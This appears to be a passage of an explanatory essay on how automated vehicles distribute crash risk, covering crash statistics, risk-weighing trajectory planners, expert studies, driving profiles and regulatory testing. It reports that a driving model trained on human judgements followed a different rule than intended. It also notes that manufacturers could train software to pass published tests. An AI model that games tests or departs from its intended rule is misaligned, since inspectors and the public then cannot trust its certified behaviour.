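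Neither comparison covers motorways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that they account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

### What a lower total can hide

Waymo's table shows safety gains for every type of road user, which is good evidence against the fear that automated cars protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers.

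But a group can become safer overall while some of its members face more risk. Suppose, using an invented breakdown by age, that the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would have injured 88 adults and 5 children, and that Waymo's 7 crashes injured 1 adult and 6 children. Waymo's published totals would be the same, and pedestrians as a whole would still be 93 percent safer, but children would be slightly worse off.

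Reducing crashes by the same percentage for pedestrians and cyclists could still leave them with unequal risks. Waymo calculates crash rates per mile its cars drive, not per mile people walk or cycle. If there are ten pedestrians for every cyclist on the same streets, nine crashes with cyclists mean a much higher remaining risk per cyclist than seven crashes with pedestrians mean per pedestrian. A regulator has to decide whether fairness means reducing everyone's risk by the same proportion or leaving everyone with the same risk.

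Automated cars appear safer for passengers partly because many of the cars that crash are empty. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes with human drivers. When Jang counted only automated cars with people inside, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so occupancy accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Empty cars hardly affect the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are just as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one. Waymo says that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off airbags fell about as much as injury crashes.

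### Whether any crash was a dilemma situation

None of the crashes these researchers describe was clearly a dilemma, and in most, the automated car could have done nothing to change who was hurt. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal filing about a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach. Another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. The crash, which sent the cyclist to hospital with serious injuries, counts as one involving an automated vehicle.

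In the best-known cases, the software assessed the situation incorrectly. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, the system had trouble identifying her at the roadside and then failed to predict that she would cross. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, then dragged them while trying to pull over. Pulling over after a collision normally protects other traffic, but here it probably made the injuries worse, because the software had not recognised that someone was underneath.

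A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation. The case would be a dilemma only if the car could have avoided the child by endangering someone else.

Dilemmas could still go unnoticed in the records. The operator writes the account of each crash, and the federal form doesn't require it to list the other manoeuvres the software evaluated. A crash in which the car hit one vehicle to avoid another might be recorded as an ordinary sideswipe.

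### Thirty centimetres between a lorry and a cyclist

Crash records also miss most of the ways vehicles distribute risk in everyday driving. Suppose a car with one passenger has to drive between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. It can keep to the middle of the gap or move 30 or 60 centimetres towards the lorry. The table uses invented numbers for the chance of a serious injury in ten million passes, and leaves out the lorry driver because a collision would hardly hurt them.

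| Position | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Difference | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 30 cm towards the lorry | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 60 cm towards the lorry | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

Moving the car 30 centimetres away from the cyclist and toward the lorry lowers the cyclist's risk by 2 units and raises the passenger's by 3. Moving it another 30 centimetres raises the risk to both, because touching the lorry could then throw the car back across the lane into the cyclist.

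Minimising total risk keeps the car in the middle. Minimising the risk to the worst-off person moves it 30 centimetres, and equalising risk moves it 60. The last result shows the main weakness of pure equality, which is that it ranks a position that is worse for both people above one that is slightly unequal. Few people would defend that result, though many would want equality to be given some weight.

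If the car is empty, the passenger risk is zero and all three rules choose 30 centimetres. Since about half of driverless crashes involve empty cars, a regulator could require empty vehicles to give cyclists more room without deciding how to weigh passengers' safety against cyclists'. But a robotaxi would then drive differently on its way to a customer than with the customer on board, which other road users might find hard to predict.

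The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. If waiting cut both risks to nearly zero, the car would do so under all three rules, because none of them counts the passenger's time. Like the German commission's call to minimise risk, they don't specify how much delay a cyclist's safety is worth.

### Planners that weigh risk

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) turned such rules into software. They built a trajectory planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds. The planner generates many possible paths and predicts where other road users might go. For each path, it calculates each person's risk by multiplying the estimated chance of hitting them by the estimated harm from a collision, which depends on the speeds, masses and angle of impact.

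The planner then scores each path on total risk, on how unequally the risk falls and on the position of the worst-off person. It also accounts for who is responsible for a danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk. The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic situations. A programmer can change its behaviour by adjusting the weight of each principle.

In a simplified version applied to the lorry and the cyclist, the score adds the total, the difference and the higher risk. With equal weights, the middle scores 21, the 30-centimetre position 15 and the 60-centimetre position 18. The car takes the position with the lowest score, so it moves 30 centimetres. It would stay in the middle only if the total counted more than seven times as much as each of the other two. People who disagree about the principles would therefore get the same driving over a wide range of weights. A legislature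 might find it easier to agree on a passing distance than on the weights behind it.

Later researchers have taken the weights from different sources. The planner in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses regional guidelines. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead trained a reward model to predict people's judgements. Two students with no training in ethics compared pairs of manoeuvres in simulated unavoidable crashes and picked the one they considered more ethical. A driving model learned to choose manoeuvres that the reward model scored highly.

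The researchers intended the driving model to minimise casualties, but it chose the manoeuvre that did so in only 42.5 percent of the test scenarios. Always swerving left would have minimised casualties in half of the full set. In roughly half the scenarios, the model chose self-sacrifice over the option with the fewest casualties because the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice. The model did much better when the researchers trained it directly on a programmed reward instead of human judgements.

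Two raters cannot represent the public, and 200 scenarios are very few, but the experiment still illustrates a practical risk for a uniform mandate. A manufacturer could try to follow the mandated rule, train its software on human judgements, and end up with software that follows a different rule.

### What experts would weigh when overtaking a cyclist

The lorry example reduces the problem to two people, with one number for each. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) examines a fuller case. In the study, 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, watched a video of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines, which the car is not allowed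 to cross. The opposite lane is empty.

If the car normally drives at 40 kilometres an hour, following the cyclist for a kilometre delays the passenger by a minute and a half. The car would pass too close to the cyclist if it overtook within the lane, and would break the law if it left plenty of room.

The researchers sorted the experts' answers about what a car should consider into 13 kinds of reasons, from moral principles to the control of steering and brakes. In the overtaking case, the experts consistently put safety first, were flexible about the traffic rule, and gave some weight to efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. The researchers used these findings to derive a framework in which a car may depart from a rule, within limits, if strict obedience would undermine more important values.

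This is a sensible account of how careful people drive, but it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether a minute and a half justifies any extra risk to the cyclist. People who all put safety first can still disagree about that. The researchers also recruited their sample through their own contacts and referrals, and the experts answered as professionals rather than as people who cycle on that road. A regulator who adopted the framework would have to say which traffic rules a car may break, because a car allowed to cross a double line when its software rates the move as safe may sometimes cross when it isn't.

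### Driving styles on sale

Some drivers can already choose how their car distributes everyday risk. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human watches the road. Drivers pick a driving profile, and in October 2025 the company added one called Mad Max that drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information, and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

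NHTSA had gone further in an earlier case, which involved some Tesla driving profiles that let cars roll through certain stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour when no one seemed to be near. After the agency raised the matter, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles in early 2022 and removed the function.

In the earlier case, users had to obey traffic law, such as stopping at stop signs, but within the law they could choose a driving style that others might find threatening. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car following one second behind another leaves a gap of 28 metres, while a car following two seconds behind leaves 56. The person in front bears much of the extra risk from the shorter gap.

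These profiles are weaker evidence for user settings than they appear. They adjust speed and distance, and no carmaker appears to sell a control that decides whom to hit in a crash, as the ethical knob would. NHTSA's answer also depends on having a human driver to hold responsible. In a driverless car, someone else would have to be responsible for the same profile, presumably the company that offered it. IIHS found in 2020 that deliberate decisions such as speeding had contributed to about 40 percent of the crashes it studied, so a car that followed its riders' preferences could lose some of its expected safety benefit.

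### A cat in San Francisco

The most prominent local dispute began on 27 October 2025, when a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular cat that lived at a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, responded with a resolution asking the state to let the voters of each county decide whether driverless cars may operate there. The city cannot decide this itself because two state agencies issue the permits.

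This dispute was about regional variation rather than a harm-allocation rule. Fielder wanted local voters to decide whether the cars could operate, not how the cars should divide risk between people, or between people and cats. A yes-or-no vote is a crude way to express a view on how to divide risk, because someone who wanted the cars to check underneath before moving off would have to choose between accepting them as they are and banning them.

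A ban on automated vehicles would also put people at risk. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 500 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same 82 million miles in the Bay Area. The IIHS result for San Francisco suggests a smaller safety benefit.

Crash totals leave out some of the good reasons residents can have to object to robotaxis. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) points to driverless cars that block cycle lanes or get in the way of ambulances. In July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient may be seriously harmed even though there was no collision. Local officials are well placed to notice such problems, which is a reason to give cities a say in where robotaxis stop and how they respond to fire crews, even if the state still controls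 permits.

### What regulators can inspect

Whatever rule a government chose, officials would need to check whether vehicles followed it. They could read the software, run the vehicles through test scenarios or study their crashes.

Reading the software works for planners with explicit weights, like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues. It works poorly for models that learned to drive from examples, because their tradeoffs are encoded in millions of numbers with no individual meaning. Tsipursky argues that regulators don't need every line of code as long as manufacturers demonstrate what a vehicle does in difficult conditions. NHTSA said in July that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which could include such demonstrations.

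Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, explains that nobody can fully inspect a driving system's behaviour in advance, so the EU's type approval tests the whole vehicle in scenarios and relies on monitoring after it goes on sale. Eriksson objects that this makes the public part of a continuing experiment. The objection is persuasive for pedestrians, who never volunteered, although new human drivers also learn on public roads.

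Test scenarios are a good way to check how a car distributes everyday risk. An inspector could simulate the lorry and the cyclist a thousand times with small variations and measure how much room the car leaves. But the legal standard gives the inspector little to compare the result with. The EU regulation limits only the overall level of risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that neither this regulation nor an earlier UN one defines risk. As a result, a car could pass whether it drove in the middle of the gap or 30 centimetres to the left.

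Crash statistics are the only direct evidence of what happens to people, but they accumulate slowly. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, a new company would need about nine million miles without a pedestrian injury to show with reasonable confidence that it did better than human drivers. Outsiders could not do this calculation for most companies, because American law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wants a national system that collects both.

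The reports are also hard to process. Teoh and colleagues read theirs by hand and consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang instead used a language model to interpret the operators' descriptions. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had run into the other party in 26 crashes, but the model's results matched in only seven of them. An official who relied on those descriptions would underestimate how often automated cars hit others.

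### Testing for forbidden preferences

Crash statistics cannot show whether a car complies with the German and EU bans on weighing personal characteristics. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles are far too few to break down by age or gender, and probably none of them involved a choice between two people.

Removing age from the software's inputs would not ensure that the car ignores age. A model that drives from camera images can detect height, gait and clothing, and may respond to age through them. The practical alternative is a paired test, in which inspectors simulate a dilemma, replace an adult with a child, keep everything else the same and see whether the car changes its decision.

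Suppose they run 10,000 pairs and the decision changes in 200. If age doesn't affect the software's decisions, about half of those changes should favour the child, give or take 14. If 140 do, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Jang ran a similar test on the language model that read the crash reports, changing details it had been instructed to ignore. The model's classification of whether a crash was worth reporting to the police changed in 18 percent of cases overall, and in 14 percent when only the operator's name changed. A driving model is a different kind of system, but the result shows that a learned model may still use information it has been instructed to ignore.

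A difference in a paired test would not always prove a violation, since the bans probably still let a car slow down earlier for a child in ordinary traffic. Inspectors could reduce this problem by giving both figures the same movements and testing only unavoidable collisions. They would also need to check how reliably the car detects each figure. If its cameras recognised adults sooner than children, children would get less protection even though the software never weighed their age, so a ban on weighing age would not cover the defect.

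Passing such a test is evidence of how a vehicle behaves in the scenarios that inspectors tried, but it doesn't prove how the vehicle will behave in others. Manufacturers could train their software to pass a published test, so inspectors would have to keep some scenarios secret and vary them. They would also have to repeat the test after major updates, which can reach a whole fleet within two weeks.
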